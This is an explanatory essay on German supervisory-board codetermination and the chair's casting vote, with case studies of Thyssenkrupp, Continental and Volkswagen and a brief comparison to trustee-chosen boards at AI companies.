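# German board codetermination and the chair's casting vote as a model for AI company boards with employee or trustee seats

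## How German boards divide seats and break ties

Codetermination (in German, *Mitbestimmung*) is the legal right of employees to elect members of their company's board. In a German company with more than 2,000 employees, the workforce elects half of the supervisory board, which appoints and monitors the managers, and the shareholders elect the other half. If the members tie twice on the same question, the chair gets a second vote. The shareholder side can choose the chair alone, which gives it slightly more power than the employee side.

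The idea of codetermination dates from the early years of German industrialisation, according to a 1979 constitutional judgment reproduced by the legal publisher Haufe. Laws of 1920 and 1922 created works councils, which represent staff in each workplace, and gave some of their members seats on supervisory boards. The Nazi regime abolished both laws. After the war, parliament restored employee seats in stages. It began with coal and steel companies in 1951, gave employees a third of the seats in other companies in 1952, and gave them half the seats in large companies generally under the Codetermination Act of 1976.

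Some AI developers now also let people with no ownership stake in the company help choose its board. At Anthropic, a body of trustees elects a majority of the directors, and at OpenAI, a foundation appoints the board. These companies must decide what happens when investors disagree with the other board members, as German companies have had to do for decades. The German answer depends on fairly small details of procedure.

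### Two boards with separate jobs

A German stock corporation has two boards, and nobody may be a full member of both. The management board runs the company "on its own responsibility" under section 76 of the Stock Corporation Act (English text published by the legal database juris). The supervisory board appoints the members of the management board for terms of up to five years, sets their pay, receives regular reports from them and may inspect the books. It can dismiss them early only for grave cause, such as gross dereliction of duty, inability to manage, or a vote of no confidence by the shareholders' general meeting. In a listed company, the supervisory board must meet at least four times a year, so serving on it is part-time work.

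The supervisory board may not take over management. Under Section 111, however, certain types of transaction need its consent, and either the company's articles or the supervisory board must list these types. The board can therefore veto specific large decisions but cannot order the managers to do something else.

If the supervisory board vetoes a transaction, the management board can put it to the general meeting, which can approve it with three-quarters of the votes cast. The articles may not require a larger majority. Employees have no vote in the general meeting, which also controls the articles, the company's capital and its dissolution. But according to Frankfurt School of Finance & Management's *Corporate Governance in Germany* (2025), even the articles cannot give the general meeting the power to choose managers, which belongs to the supervisory board. A shareholder who wants a new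 chief executive therefore needs the supervisory board to appoint one, and employees may hold half its seats.

### Who fills the seats

Two workforce-size thresholds determine how many supervisory board seats employees get. Under the lower one, set by the Federal Ministry of Justice and Consumer Protection's *Act on One-Third Participation of Employees in the Supervisory Board* (2004), employees elect a third of the members in companies with more than 500 employees. Stock corporations registered before 10 August 1994 must keep the one-third share even with fewer than 500 employees, unless they are family-owned. Economists have used that cut-off date to compare otherwise similar companies.

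Above 2,000 employees the 1976 Act applies, and with it parity, meaning equal numbers of shareholder and employee seats. The text used here is Gesetze im Internet's *Act on the Co-determination of Employees* (1976), an English version from the federal government's online collection of statutes. The size of the board depends on the size of the workforce:

| Employees | Shareholder seats | Employee seats | Of the employee seats, union representatives |
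|---|---|---|---|
| Over 2,000, up to 10,000 | 6 | 6 | 2 |
| Over 10,000, up to 20,000 | 8 | 8 | 2 |
| Over 20,000 | 10 | 10 | 3 |

A company may choose a larger board than its headcount requires, as long as it is one of these three sizes. As a result, German boards are large by international standards. A 2023 study by the Frankfurt School's governance institute found an average of 15.5 supervisory board members, compared with 11 directors on American boards.

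Employees of the companies a parent company controls count as the parent's own (section 5), so a holding company with a small head office can still have a 20-seat board. The Act exempts companies that "directly and essentially" pursue political, religious, charitable, educational, scientific or artistic aims, as well as publishers of news and opinion. Because a company must pursue such an aim directly, a manufacturer that gives its profits to a charity is not exempt, and its employees keep their seats.

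The employee side of a 20-seat board consists of seven employees of the company and three trade union representatives. One of the seven employees must come from the executive staff (*leitende Angestellte*), the senior managers below board level. Unions that have members in the company nominate the union representatives, but the workforce elects them. The executive staff choose the candidates for their seat by secret ballot, and the general electorate then votes on those candidates. In companies with more than 8,000 employees, elected delegates normally do the voting, and in smaller ones the employees vote directly. In either case, the employees can switch to the other method.

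Shareholders cannot elect or remove employee members. The electorate that filled the seat can remove a member with three-quarters of its votes. The only other way is through a court, which can remove any member for grave cause if the supervisory board asks it to.

### How the shareholder side gets the chair

Under Section 27, the board first tries to elect its chair and vice-chair from among its own members by a two-thirds majority of its full statutory membership. On a 20-seat board that means 14 votes, which neither side has alone.

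If either election falls short of 14 votes, the board holds a second ballot for both posts. The shareholder members alone then elect the chair, and the employee members alone elect the vice-chair, each by a majority of the votes cast. Six of the ten shareholder members can therefore install a chair whom every employee member opposes. The shareholder members know this before the first ballot, so they have no reason to accept a candidate they dislike. An employee representative could become chair only by winning the first ballot, which would take at least four shareholder votes even if all ten employee members agreed.

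Summaries of the law often misstate how the chair is chosen. The Act gives management no part in the election, but a machine-translated English page from the metalworkers' union IG Metall says management appoints the chair. That would let managers pick the head of the body that hires and dismisses them. Eurofound, the European Union's agency for research on working life, says the shareholders' representatives elect the chair. This is right about who holds the power but omits the first ballot.

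### The second vote

Most decisions need a majority of the votes cast (section 29). Suppose the shareholder side of a full 20-seat board proposes a motion that the employee side opposes, and everyone votes with their own side. The vote is tied 10 to 10. The board can then vote again on the same subject. If that ballot is also tied, the chair gets a second vote, and the motion passes 11 to 10. The vice-chair never has a second vote, even when standing in for the chair. An absent chair can still cast the second vote, because the Act lets the chair submit both votes in writing.

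The chair's casting vote only breaks ties. If one shareholder member of a 20-member board votes with the employees against a motion, the motion loses 9 to 11 on the first ballot and the casting vote is never used. Similarly, a motion from the employee side needs one shareholder member's support to pass, and the chair can then only vote against it.

Abstentions are harder because their effect depends on which majority the law requires. Sportbund Rheinhessen, a regional sports federation that advises its clubs on the law of associations, gives the example of a meeting of ten members in which five vote yes, four vote no and one abstains. If the rule is a majority of votes cast, the abstention is not counted and the motion passes by 5 to 4. If the rule is a majority of members present, the motion needs six votes and fails. The example concerns club law, but section 29 also uses the phrase "votes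 cast". If that phrase is read the same way, a shareholder member who abstains leaves the vote at 9 to 10, and the shareholder side loses, again without a tie.

The general condition is simple. Let *j* be the number of shareholder members who vote against their own side and *k* the number who abstain, and let *x* and *y* be the same two numbers for the employee side. If all 20 members attend and the chair stays loyal, a motion from the shareholder side gets 10 − *j* − *k* + *x* votes for and 10 − *x* − *y* + *j* against. The casting vote means that equality is enough, so the motion passes whenever

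2*x* + *y* ≥ 2*j* + *k*.

If every member votes with their own side, the vote ties and the shareholders win through the chair's casting vote. A member who votes with the other side shifts the margin by two, because one side loses a vote and the other gains it. If one shareholder representative does this, the shareholder side needs one employee representative to vote with it, or two to abstain, to restore the tie.

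The casting vote protects shareholders against a united employee side, but not against a split among themselves. The likelihood of such a split depends on the company, though German law helps keep the shareholder side together. The general meeting elects its members by majority, without proportional seats for minority shareholders, and can remove them early with three-quarters of the votes cast. The articles may also let particular shareholders appoint up to a third of the shareholder members directly, and a shareholder can recall its appointees at any time. In 59% of German companies, the three largest shareholders together hold more than half of the equity, compared with 15% in the United States, according to OECD figures cited by the Frankfurt School of Finance & Management. This concentration helps the shareholder side vote together when the large owners agree, but if they disagree, each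 may have its own people on the board.

### The longer route for choosing managers

The supervisory board's most important power is appointing managers, and section 31 sets a slower procedure for this, with up to three ballots. The English translation on Gesetze im Internet uses "casting vote" for the chair's extra power in both section 29 and section 31, but the two rules differ.

In the first ballot, a candidate needs two-thirds of the members' votes, or 14 of 20. If no candidate gets them, a mediation committee has a month to propose one. The committee has four members: the chair, the vice-chair, and one further member from each side. It is evenly divided and has no tie-break, but the board can go on to the next ballot even if mediation fails, according to the judges' summary of the procedure in Haufe. Members may also nominate candidates other than the committee's.

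The second ballot requires only a simple majority of the members' votes, or 11 of 20. If that fails too, the board votes a third time, and the chair has two votes. The German text does not require a tie for this, although it does in section 29. The ten shareholder members can therefore reach the 11 votes they need if they vote together.

A candidate backed by all ten shareholder members needs four employee votes to be appointed in the first ballot, one in the second, and none in the third. The employee members can force a delay of some weeks and a formal attempt at mediation, but they cannot block the appointment if the shareholder members stay united. Dismissals follow the same steps and also require grave cause.

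Here the proposal needs a majority of all members' votes, rather than of the votes cast, so an abstention has the effect of a No. In the notation above, the third ballot succeeds only if *x* ≥ *j* + *k*. Employee abstentions no longer appear in the formula because they no longer help the shareholder side, while each shareholder abstention must be offset by an employee who votes in favour. The table compares the two rules on a 20-seat board for a shareholder-side proposal that the chair supports.

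| How the members vote | Ordinary decision (section 29) | Appointing a manager, third ballot (section 31) |
|---|---|---|
| Both sides united: 10 for, 10 against | Tie, repeated tie, then passes 11 to 10 | Passes with 11 votes |
| One shareholder member crosses over: 9 for, 11 against | Fails; no casting vote | Fails with 10 votes |
| One shareholder member abstains: 9 for, 10 against | Fails; no casting vote | Fails with 10 votes |
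| One employee member abstains: 10 for, 9 against | Passes in the first ballot | Passes with 11 votes |
| One member of each side abstains: 9 for, 9 against | Tie, repeated tie, then passes 10 to 9 | Fails with 10 votes |

The last row is the exception, because two abstentions that would cancel each other out in an ordinary vote are enough to block a chief executive's appointment.

The employee side has no effective vote on one matter. When a codetermined company holds at least a quarter of another codetermined company, its supervisory board must decide how to use those shares on certain basic questions, including the election of the other company's board. Under section 32, a majority of the shareholder members alone makes that decision. Without this rule, employees of a parent company could influence the shareholder seats on its subsidiary's board in addition to holding their own seats.

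### The 1979 judgment

Nine companies and 29 employers' associations almost immediately brought constitutional complaints against the Act, arguing among other things that it violated shareholders' right to property. They had some reason to suspect its purpose, because the government's 1974 draft had aimed at codetermination with equal rights and equal weight. Parliament changed the draft substantially after expert hearings, but the complainants argued that the final version still established equality in effect.

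On 1 March 1979 the Federal Constitutional Court upheld the Act (Bundesverfassungsgericht, 1979). The court defined parity strictly, by power rather than by number of seats. Two sides have parity if neither can force a decision without the consent of at least part of the other. The Act falls short of this standard because the side that provides the chair prevails in a conflict. This gives the shareholders what the judges called a "slight preponderance" (*leichtes Übergewicht*).

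The complainants' best argument was that no company can withstand constant open conflict with its workforce, so shareholders would have to compromise anyway and the second vote would be worthless. The judges answered that any system in which shareholders outvote employees carries a risk of confrontation, however large or small the margin. They also held that shareholders still have a power the law gives them, even if they choose not to use it. Even when the two sides cooperate, the judges added, the employees depend more on reaching an agreement, since they are the ones who lose if the talks fail.

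That last point seems right. A casting vote can shape a compromise that the board then adopts unanimously, so the number of times chairs have used it will understate its effect. The effect may still be small, because a chair who expects strikes or bad publicity after an 11 to 10 vote also has reasons to give way. The judges did not try to weigh that pressure against the pressure the casting vote puts on employee representatives.

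The complainants also objected that a few shareholder members could join the employees and outvote the majority of the owners. The Bundesverfassungsgericht accepted that this could happen, even in the election of the chair, but saw no violation in it. It reasoned that shareholders routinely outvote one another, and that the same alliance is possible on a board where employees have only a third of the seats. The judges also did not accept that employees would always vote as a block against divided shareholders. They reasoned that workers, executive staff and union officials have clearly different interests, while the majority rule for electing shareholder members makes the shareholder side more cohesive. They regarded absences as exceptional and thought written votes could largely make up for them.

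The court set out a three-part test for property rights. A legislature stays within its powers at least when codetermination does not allow decisions about the invested capital against the will of all the shareholders, does not take away their control over the selection of managers, and leaves them the final say (*Letztentscheidungsrecht*). The 1976 Act met all three conditions, mainly because of the casting vote. Without it, a united employee side could have blocked both ordinary decisions and appointments indefinitely.

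The judges held that a final say for shareholders is enough to make codetermination constitutional, but they expressly left open whether a law without one would also be constitutional. Coal and steel companies had by then worked for more than 20 years under a system in which a neutral member acceptable to both sides takes the place of the casting vote. The judges cited that experience as evidence that strong codetermination does not paralyse a company. They also found that the Act rested on a defensible forecast of its effects, and that the legislature would have a duty to correct it if it did lasting damage to how companies function.

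The union side welcomed the result but was unimpressed by the law. The labour lawyer Kittner (1979) described the Act as clearly below parity, and wondered what kind of political climate made such a spectacular trial necessary for so modest a measure. Little dispute remained over the legal effect of the chair's second vote.

### The American board, and four questions

American companies have a single board of directors, which may include executives. The chief executive is usually a member and sometimes the chair, so management partly supervises itself. Employees have no legal right to seats. In Delaware, where many large American companies incorporate, a board decision normally needs a majority of the directors present. A tie therefore defeats a motion, and an abstention has the same effect as a vote against it. The chair has no second vote unless the company's charter provides one.

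The charter can, however, divide the shares into classes, give one class ten votes per share, or let the holders of one class elect a fixed number of directors. Founders have long used such classes to keep control after selling most of the company. A company can instead create a class of shares with little or no financial value and give it to people who will elect directors without having money at stake.

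A public benefit corporation is an American company whose directors must balance shareholders' financial returns, the interests of people the company materially affects, and a public purpose written into its charter. This form changes what directors must consider but not who elects them, and in Delaware only shareholders with a minimum holding can sue to enforce the balancing duty. German codetermination instead changes who sits on the board.

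These systems are different enough that comparing them feature by feature soon becomes confusing. Four questions are more useful. They apply to any non-owner seat, meaning a board seat whose holder is chosen by people other than shareholders with a financial stake:

1. Who chooses the non-owner members? Under the 1976 Act the workforce does, and the owners can neither block its choice nor reverse it.
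2. Who decides a tie? The German chair does, and the shareholder side can always choose the chair if it holds together.
3. Who can change the rules? A German company cannot abolish its employee seats by rewriting its articles, because the seats come from an Act of parliament. Seats that exist only in a charter are open to an override, a procedure by which shareholders or others can remove or rewrite the rights attached to them.
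4. Whose interests do these members carry? German employee members owe the same legal duty of care to the company as everyone else on the board, but the people who elect them have their own jobs at stake. Trustees may have no comparable group behind them, and may have to speak for people who will never vote on their performance.

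## Thyssenkrupp and Continental: the casting vote in use

At Thyssenkrupp, an industrial group based in Essen, the chair clearly used the second vote against the employee side. It is less certain that this happened at Continental, which makes tyres and car parts. Its supervisory board approved two plant closures in 2020, but the company did not announce how the members had voted.

### Thyssenkrupp sells a fifth of its steel business

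At the end of April 2024, Thyssenkrupp's management board agreed in principle to sell 20% of the steel business to EP Corporate Group (EPCG), the holding company of the Czech billionaire Daniel Křetínský. The partnership would mainly concern energy supplies. The plan was to raise EPCG's share to 50% later and to separate the steel business from the group, according to the German news agency dpa-AFX (2024). The increase to 50% probably mattered more to employees than the initial sale, because Thyssenkrupp would still control the business with an 80% stake but not with half.

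The supervisory board voted on 23 May. The employee representatives opposed the sale, and it passed "with the second vote of the Chairman", as Thyssenkrupp (2024) announced the same day. The company gave no tally, but a chair can use the second vote only after two ties, so the shareholder side either voted together or gained as many votes from the employee side as it lost. If all 20 members attended and voted with their own side, the final count was 11 to 10. In that case, the representative of the executive staff, who might be expected to lean towards management, also voted against the sale.

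The steel subsidiary also has its own supervisory board, where coal and steel rules apply and a neutral member takes the place of the casting vote. That did not help the employees here, because the parent company owned the shares and its board decided whether to sell them.

The future of the steel business remained unsettled after the vote. At the end of August 2024, Sigmar Gabriel, a former German vice-chancellor, resigned as chair of the subsidiary's supervisory board, along with three other members, after a public quarrel with the parent over restructuring and funding. The subsidiary's chief executive, Bernhard Osburg, and two other managers also left. In late September Thyssenkrupp (2024) named Ilse Henne, a member of its own management board, as the new chair and confirmed Dennis Grimm as spokesman of the subsidiary's executives. The quarrel was mainly about money, so it would be wrong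 to treat the resignations as a direct result of the casting vote.

The chair's second vote had secured approval for the sale of a 20% stake to Křetínský's group as the first step of a partnership. In autumn 2025 Thyssenkrupp and the group ended their talks about the next step, a joint venture with equal shares, without agreement, and the group agreed to return its stake and get its money back.

### Continental closes two plants

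On 1 September 2020 Continental's management board announced cuts affecting 30,000 jobs worldwide, 13,000 of them in Germany. That was almost one in four of the company's German jobs, according to IG Metall's *Zeit für Perspektiven!* (2020), a leaflet asking people to sign a petition against the plan. The union also objected that management had refused to guarantee jobs.

On 30 September the supervisory board passed four resolutions, listed in Continental's *Enhancing Competitiveness, Safeguarding Viability* (2020). One ended a joint venture with the lighting company Osram, and the other three concerned German sites:

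| Site | Decision | Jobs affected |
|---|---|---|
| Aachen | End tyre production at the end of 2021 | About 1,800 of 2,000 |
| Karben | End production of car electronics by the end of 2023, close the site by the end of 2024 | About 900 |
| Regensburg | Change, move or cut jobs by 2024 | About 2,100 of 7,600 |

Continental argued that its European tyre plants had too much capacity in a market that would not grow soon. According to Tyrepress' *Axing for the sake of axing* (2020), the chemical workers' union IG BCE answered that the Aachen plant had earned double-digit margins over the years and had stayed profitable even during the coronavirus lockdown. Both claims can be true, because a company with too many plants may close a profitable one if the others can take over its production more cheaply. Shareholders gain from such a closure while the people in Aachen lose their jobs, so shareholder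 and employee representatives on a board have most reason to disagree about decisions of this kind.

Of the two cases, only the Thyssenkrupp vote is a confirmed use of the casting vote. Continental is sometimes cited as another, but the company announced that the board had approved the measures without disclosing the votes or mentioning a second vote. If the shareholder side was united, either the whole employee side opposed the closures and the chair, Wolfgang Reitzle, broke the tie, or at least one employee member abstained, stayed away or voted in favour.

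The employees in Aachen afterwards won more time and softer terms, but the plant still closed. Continental postponed the end of production by a year, to the end of 2022, and planned to reduce the workforce in steps from 1,800 to as few as 1,200. Up to 500 people would stay into 2023 to prepare the final closure. BRF, the public broadcaster of Belgium's German-speaking community, also reported retraining and, according to the unions, a commitment to avoid compulsory redundancies where possible. The World Socialist Web Site (2021), which is hostile to both the company and the unions, reported that by May 2021 hundreds of workers were already leaving through severance agreements and expiring temporary contracts.

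### A threat that works without being carried out

Nobody seems to have published a count of how often German chairs use the second vote. Supervisory boards meet in confidence, and outsiders usually learn of a casting vote only if the company announces it or someone talks to the press. The best available evidence is *I.M.U.-Aufsichtsrätebefragung 2019/2020* (Sekanina and Bacinski, 2021), a survey of 506 employee representatives conducted in autumn 2019 for an institute of the Hans-Böckler-Stiftung, a foundation close to the unions. A clear majority said that the casting vote considerably weakened their position, above all as a threat. The respondents have an interest in saying so, and the survey did not measure what boards would have decided without the rule. But a simple bargaining model shows why their answer makes sense.

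Suppose the shareholder side wants to close a plant. The closure is worth *V* to the shareholders, and they would lose *F* to strikes, bad publicity and reduced cooperation if they forced it through against the employee side. The employee side offers to support the closure in return for concessions that cost the shareholders *C*.

If the two sides fail to agree, the chair can break the tie, which leaves the shareholders with *V* − *F*. A deal leaves them with *V* − *C*, so they will accept concessions only up to *F*. If a tie instead defeated the motion, as it normally would on an American board, the shareholders would get nothing without a deal, so they would accept concessions up to *V*.

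The casting vote matters only when forcing the closure through would cost the shareholders less than the closure is worth to them. Suppose the closure is worth €100 million and forcing it through would cost €20 million. The casting vote then reduces the most the employees can obtain from €100 million to €20 million, even if the board approves a compromise unanimously and the chair never votes twice. If forcing the closure through would instead cost €120 million, the shareholders would rather keep the plant open. A threat to use the casting vote would not be credible, and the limit would be €100 million with or without it.

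If both sides knew these numbers exactly, they would always settle and the chair would never need the second vote. In practice they may misjudge each other. Employee members are also elected, and a representative who agrees to a closure in return for a modest payment may lose the next election. Such a member may prefer to vote No and lose 11 to 10, so that voters can see they opposed the closure. A casting vote can therefore result from a failed negotiation or from the employee side's preference to be outvoted. The published statements on Thyssenkrupp do not show which happened, because they give no details of any talks before the vote.

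Shareholders also sometimes choose not to use the second vote, and some have reportedly agreed informally not to use it on procedural questions. They give up little by making such promises and can withdraw them at any time, which is probably why employee representatives do not regard the promises as a solution.

### What employees can still gain

In the model, employees gain by making *F* larger, and most of the ways to do so are outside the boardroom. Board procedure adds little delay to ordinary decisions, because section 29 of the Codetermination Act sets no waiting period between the first and second ballots. A board can in principle go from a first tie to a casting vote in one meeting.

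The works council can cause more delay. Under the Works Constitution Act, an employer planning a closure must negotiate with the council over whether, when and how to go ahead. It must also negotiate a social plan, which compensates employees who lose out, for example through severance pay. If the two sides cannot agree on the social plan, a conciliation committee with a neutral chair can impose one, but the committee cannot forbid the closure. So a company that wants to close a plant by a certain date has reason to offer better terms in return for a quick agreement.

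Employers see this delay as a real drawback. According to dpa-AFX's *Arbeitgeber* (2026), in September 2026 they called for limits on works councils' involvement and for faster procedures, so that they could act more freely in crises and restructurings. Their demand concerned works councils, not boards, but the same people often sit on both, and what they learn as board members helps them judge how badly the company needs a quick deal.

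Information is probably the most dependable benefit of a board seat. Employee representatives receive the same reports as shareholder representatives and see major plans before the board votes. They can question the figures, ask for alternatives and propose changes that the shareholder side may accept on their merits. They must keep company secrets, so they cannot take the documents to a public meeting. Confidentiality mattered less at Continental because management had announced the cuts a month before the board vote, which gave the unions time for a public campaign. The petition did not stop the vote, and the delay in Aachen came only afterwards.

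A separate agreement on jobs can also outlast the board decision that prompted it. Continental promised in its announcement to work out a plan with the employee representatives for competitive production in Regensburg, covering retraining and more flexible working. Such a commitment does not reverse a board's decision, but it can affect how many people lose their jobs and on what terms. A board seat gives employees some influence over such an agreement, but a well-organised union could seek one without any seats, so it is hard to say how much of the Aachen result was due to codetermination.

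### The dispute over the casting vote in 2026

When the Act turned fifty in 2026, much of the disagreement over it dated from its passage. Göres (2026), in *50 Jahre Mitbestimmungsgesetz*, recalled that both sides opposed it in 1976. The employers' confederation warned that it would restrict entrepreneurial freedom, while the German Trade Union Confederation (DGB) objected to the chair's second vote.

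The DGB still objects to the casting vote. In May 2026 its congress adopted, with amendments, the motion *Antrag B03*, which calls for one codetermination law for all types of company, with parity boards at first in those with more than 500 employees. The law would list decisions that always need the supervisory board's consent, including site closures, investments and company strategy. For these decisions, the chair would lose the second vote and the board would instead gain a neutral person whom both sides would have to agree on, as in the coal and steel industry.

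Unions argue that equal seats mean little if one side wins every tie, especially when employees lose their jobs as a result. Under the DGB's proposal, the Continental closures would clearly have been on the list, and the sale of the Thyssenkrupp stake, as a strategic decision, probably would have been too. In both cases the shareholder side would have needed to convince the neutral person or at least one employee representative. In the bargaining model, the shareholders could no longer count on getting *V* − *F* if talks failed, so they would have reason to offer more.

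The proposal would also let a third of the board's members add types of decision to the list. On a 20-seat board that takes seven votes, and the employee side has ten, so it could extend the list on its own until the casting vote applied to almost no decisions.

One argument for keeping the casting vote is that shareholders provide the capital and bear the loss if a company keeps a failing plant open, whereas a neutral person risks nothing either way. The other argument is legal, because when the Federal Constitutional Court ruled against the employers in 1979, it left open whether a law that denied shareholders the final say would be constitutional. A law of the kind the DGB wants would almost certainly bring that question back to court. The unions could reply that shareholders would keep a veto over who the neutral person is, and that coal and steel companies have worked this way since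 1951. Neither point guarantees that the judges would allow the model in the rest of the economy.

In *Do German employers support board-level codetermination?*, Paster (2012) compared survey answers and media statements from individual firms with the positions of their associations. He found that firms tended to support codetermination individually while opposing it collectively. One possible reason is that executives who work with employee representatives every month value the relationship, while associations have to consider future legislation. But executives' support for the existing system doesn't imply support for the DGB's version, because they have only known codetermination with the casting vote in place.

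### Companies that avoid parity

By 2026 the unions had a second complaint, which was that many large companies had no parity board at all. In March, the month of the anniversary, Daniel Hay, who heads the institute behind the 2019 survey, described the Act as heavily hollowed out, according to Böckler Impuls' *Besser mit Mitbestimmung* (2026). Figures from the Hans-Böckler-Stiftung cover companies with more than 2,000 employees that are not exempt because of political, religious or similar aims:

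| | 2019 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Parity board | 638 (67.5%) | 656 (60.5%) |
| Legal avoidance | 194 (20.5%) | 256 (23.6%) |
| Law ignored | 113 (12.0%) | 172 (15.9%) |
| Total | 945 | 1,084 |

The number of companies with parity boards rose slightly in these three years. Their share fell because the number of large companies grew much faster, and most of the additional ones had no parity board. The news report *Bericht* (2026) cites newer figures from the institute showing that the share escaping the Act has continued to grow.

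The most common legal route is the European company, or SE (*Societas Europaea*), a company form created by European Union law. The 1976 Act does not apply to SEs. Instead, management and employee representatives negotiate about board seats when the SE is founded, and if they fail to agree, fallback rules generally preserve the existing level of codetermination. A company can therefore keep that level as it grows, which lawyers call "freezing". For example, a German company with 1,900 employees and employee representatives in a third of its supervisory board seats can become an SE and keep the one-third share when it grows to 5,000 employees. A company that converts before it has any employee seats can remain without them.

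In *Mitbestimmungsvermeidung in der Europäischen Aktiengesellschaft*, Gieseke (2024) counted 122 SEs with more than 2,000 employees at the end of 2022, including partnerships run by an SE. Only 19 had parity boards. The other 103 made up about 40% of all cases of legal avoidance in Gieseke's table and employed more than 480,000 people. According to Böckler Impuls (2024), they included the online retailer Zalando, the housing company Vonovia, the vaccine maker Biontech and Tesla's German business.

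Another variant uses a shelf SE, a ready-made company founded without employees. At its founding there is nobody to negotiate with about board seats, and the buyer can later make it the parent of a business with thousands of employees. In May 2024 the European Court of Justice ruled that European law does not generally require such a company to hold the missed negotiations later.

Companies can also use a foreign legal form, which the 1976 Act does not mention, or place a foundation at the top of a partnership. Among companies without parity, families own 66% of those that use legal gaps and 60% of those that break the law, according to a separate issue of Böckler Impuls (2024). This fits the bargaining model fairly well, because a family that controls a company has more to lose from sharing power than scattered small investors do, and can more easily agree on a change of legal form. Hay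 complains that there are no effective penalties for companies that ignore the Act.

The unions want to close these gaps and weaken the casting vote. But if parliament removed the casting vote while the SE route stayed open, shareholders would lose more control under parity, and more of them would have reason to avoid it. The DGB's motion addresses this by requiring new negotiations whenever an SE grows past a German threshold, with German law applying if the negotiations fail. It would also ban holding SEs without employees and presume abuse if a company had reached four-fifths of a threshold when it became an SE, or passed the threshold within four years.

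The government has taken up a small part of this. On 2 July 2026 it presented a reform package that included stricter rules for shelf SEs and limits on other ways of avoiding board-level codetermination. The board-level measures described in Orrick's *German Government Reform Package* (2026), a law firm's summary, do not change the casting vote. Orrick does not expect legal changes soon because much depends on European law. The owners' side opposes even these changes. In *Unternehmerische Mitbestimmung nicht verschärfen* (2024), a lobby register entry updated in June 2026, Stiftung Familienunternehmen und Politik, a foundation representing family businesses, urged the government to drop its plans for tighter SE rules.

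The European Commission has proposed the EU Inc., a new company form, and Sick (2026) warns in *Mitbestimmung zukünftig sichern* that it could become another large gap in codetermination. The DGB rejects the draft and, if it cannot stop the new form, wants to restrict it to start-ups and other young, growing companies. That restriction alone would not prevent freezing, because young companies are the ones that can choose a legal form before they have enough employees to require a parity board.

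## Volkswagen: when the owners do not vote together

Volkswagen has the same kind of parity board as Thyssenkrupp, with ten employee seats and a chair from the shareholder side who can break ties. In July 2026, this board rejected management's restructuring plan by 12 votes to 7. Employees hold only ten seats, so at least two shareholder representatives must have voted against the plan.

### Who has the votes and who fills the seats

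Volkswagen's ordinary shares carry votes, while its preferred shares normally carry none and pay a slightly higher dividend. The largest owner, Porsche SE, the holding company of the Porsche and Piëch families, has a majority of the votes with less than a third of the equity. The voting figures below come from Volkswagen's *Annual Report 2025*, and the equity figures come from Steitz and Waldersee's *Volkswagen Law*, a June 2026 news explainer.

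| Shareholder | Share of equity | Share of votes |
|---|---|---|
| Porsche SE | 31.9% | 53.3% |
| State of Lower Saxony | 11.8% | 20.0% |
| Qatar | 10% | 17.0% |
| Others | About 46% | 9.7% |

Porsche SE holds 53.3% of the votes, which would normally let it choose all ten shareholder members of Volkswagen's supervisory board. But Volkswagen's articles let Lower Saxony appoint two of them as long as it owns at least 15% of the ordinary shares. The state has appointed its premier, Olaf Lies, and its education minister, Julia Willie Hamburg. The general meeting elects the other eight, who include the head of Qatar's sovereign wealth fund.

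The best-known employee representatives are Daniela Cavallo, who leads the works council, and Christiane Benner, who leads IG Metall and is the board's vice-chair.

The families can therefore win any ordinary vote at the general meeting, but they control at most eight of the 20 board seats. Those eight are enough to elect the chair in the second ballot. The current chair, Hans Dieter Pötsch, also runs Porsche SE.

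### The Volkswagen Act

Lower Saxony's position dates from the end of the war. The Nazi regime had built the Wolfsburg factory partly with money taken from the trade unions, and after 1945 the federal government, Lower Saxony and the unions all claimed the company. In 1960 the federal and state governments agreed to turn it into a stock corporation. They sold 60% of the capital, mostly to small investors, and kept 20% each. That year's Volkswagen Act gave the agreement legal force. The federal government has long since sold its shares. *Das VW-Gesetz* (Schmid and Buhr, 2008) reports that Berthold Huber, then the head of IG Metall, told a rally in 2008 that the unions had given up their ownership claims in return for the Act.

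Under Section 4 of the Act, two-thirds of the supervisory board's members, or 14 of 20, must consent to building or moving a production plant. The section also requires more than four-fifths of the capital represented at the general meeting for resolutions that normally need three-quarters.

The first rule does not mention closures, but Steitz and Waldersee conclude that the ten employee members can veto any far-reaching plan affecting factories. That reading is plausible if a company closes one plant and moves its production to another, but weaker if the company has too much capacity and stops making the cars.

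The European Commission objected to other parts of the Act: the right of the state and the federal government to two board seats each, a rule that capped any shareholder's votes at 20%, and the four-fifths majority. The European Court of Justice agreed that these provisions deterred investors from other member states (*The Volkswagen Law restricts the free movement of capital*, 2007). Germany had argued that the rules protected workers, but it could not show why this required permanently strengthening the position of public authorities.

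Germany then repealed the voting cap and the appointment rights but kept the four-fifths majority. The bill, the Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Gesetzes über die Überführung der Anteilsrechte* (2008), explained in its notes that a company's articles could still grant appointment rights within the limits of general company law. In December 2009 Volkswagen's general meeting used the articles to give Lower Saxony its two seats back.

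The Commission sued again and asked for a fine of about €283,000 a day, because it thought the four-fifths majority also had to be removed. The European Court of Justice dismissed the case, holding that its earlier judgment had ruled against that majority only in combination with the voting cap (*La Cour de justice rejette le recours formé par la Commission*, 2013). Neither case concerned the two-thirds rule for plants, which remains in force.

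Lower Saxony's two seats now rest on Volkswagen's articles of association, which shareholders can amend only with more than four-fifths of the capital represented at the meeting. The state has a fifth of the votes, so it can block any amendment that would remove its seats.

### Counting the votes on a closure

Suppose management needs the board's consent to close a plant, and both the employees and the state oppose it. If all 20 members attend, the motion loses 8 to 12, so the chair has no tie to break. A tie would require two employee representatives to change sides or four to abstain. If only the state's members abstained, the motion would still lose 8 to 10.

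The two-thirds rule, where it applies, is even harder to satisfy. Even with the chair's second vote, a united shareholder side has only 11 of the 14 votes it needs. Because the second vote is available only to break a tie, the shareholders would have to persuade four employee members, or six if the state also voted against.

A split among the owners also affects the choice of managers. In the third ballot for a management board post, the eight shareholder members whom the state does not appoint would have nine votes with the chair's extra vote, but they need 11. The employees and the state together have 12, so in the second ballot they could appoint a chief executive whom the families oppose. In an ordinary parity company, the employee side can only delay the shareholders' choice.

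### The agreement of December 2024

In 2024 Volkswagen's management said it had to close German plants and cut pay. Autocar's *Volkswagen to cut 35,000 jobs by 2030* puts the proposed pay cut at 20%, although the company's demand in the wage talks was 10%. After months of talks and warning strikes, the company and the unions reached an agreement shortly before Christmas:

| Subject | What they agreed |
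|---|---|
| Jobs | Up to 35,000 fewer in Germany by 2030 |
| Job security | A guarantee for most German operations until 2030 |
| Pay | No cut in basic pay, but employees gave up rises of about 5% for the time being and part of their bonuses |
| Capacity | 734,000 fewer vehicles a year at German plants |
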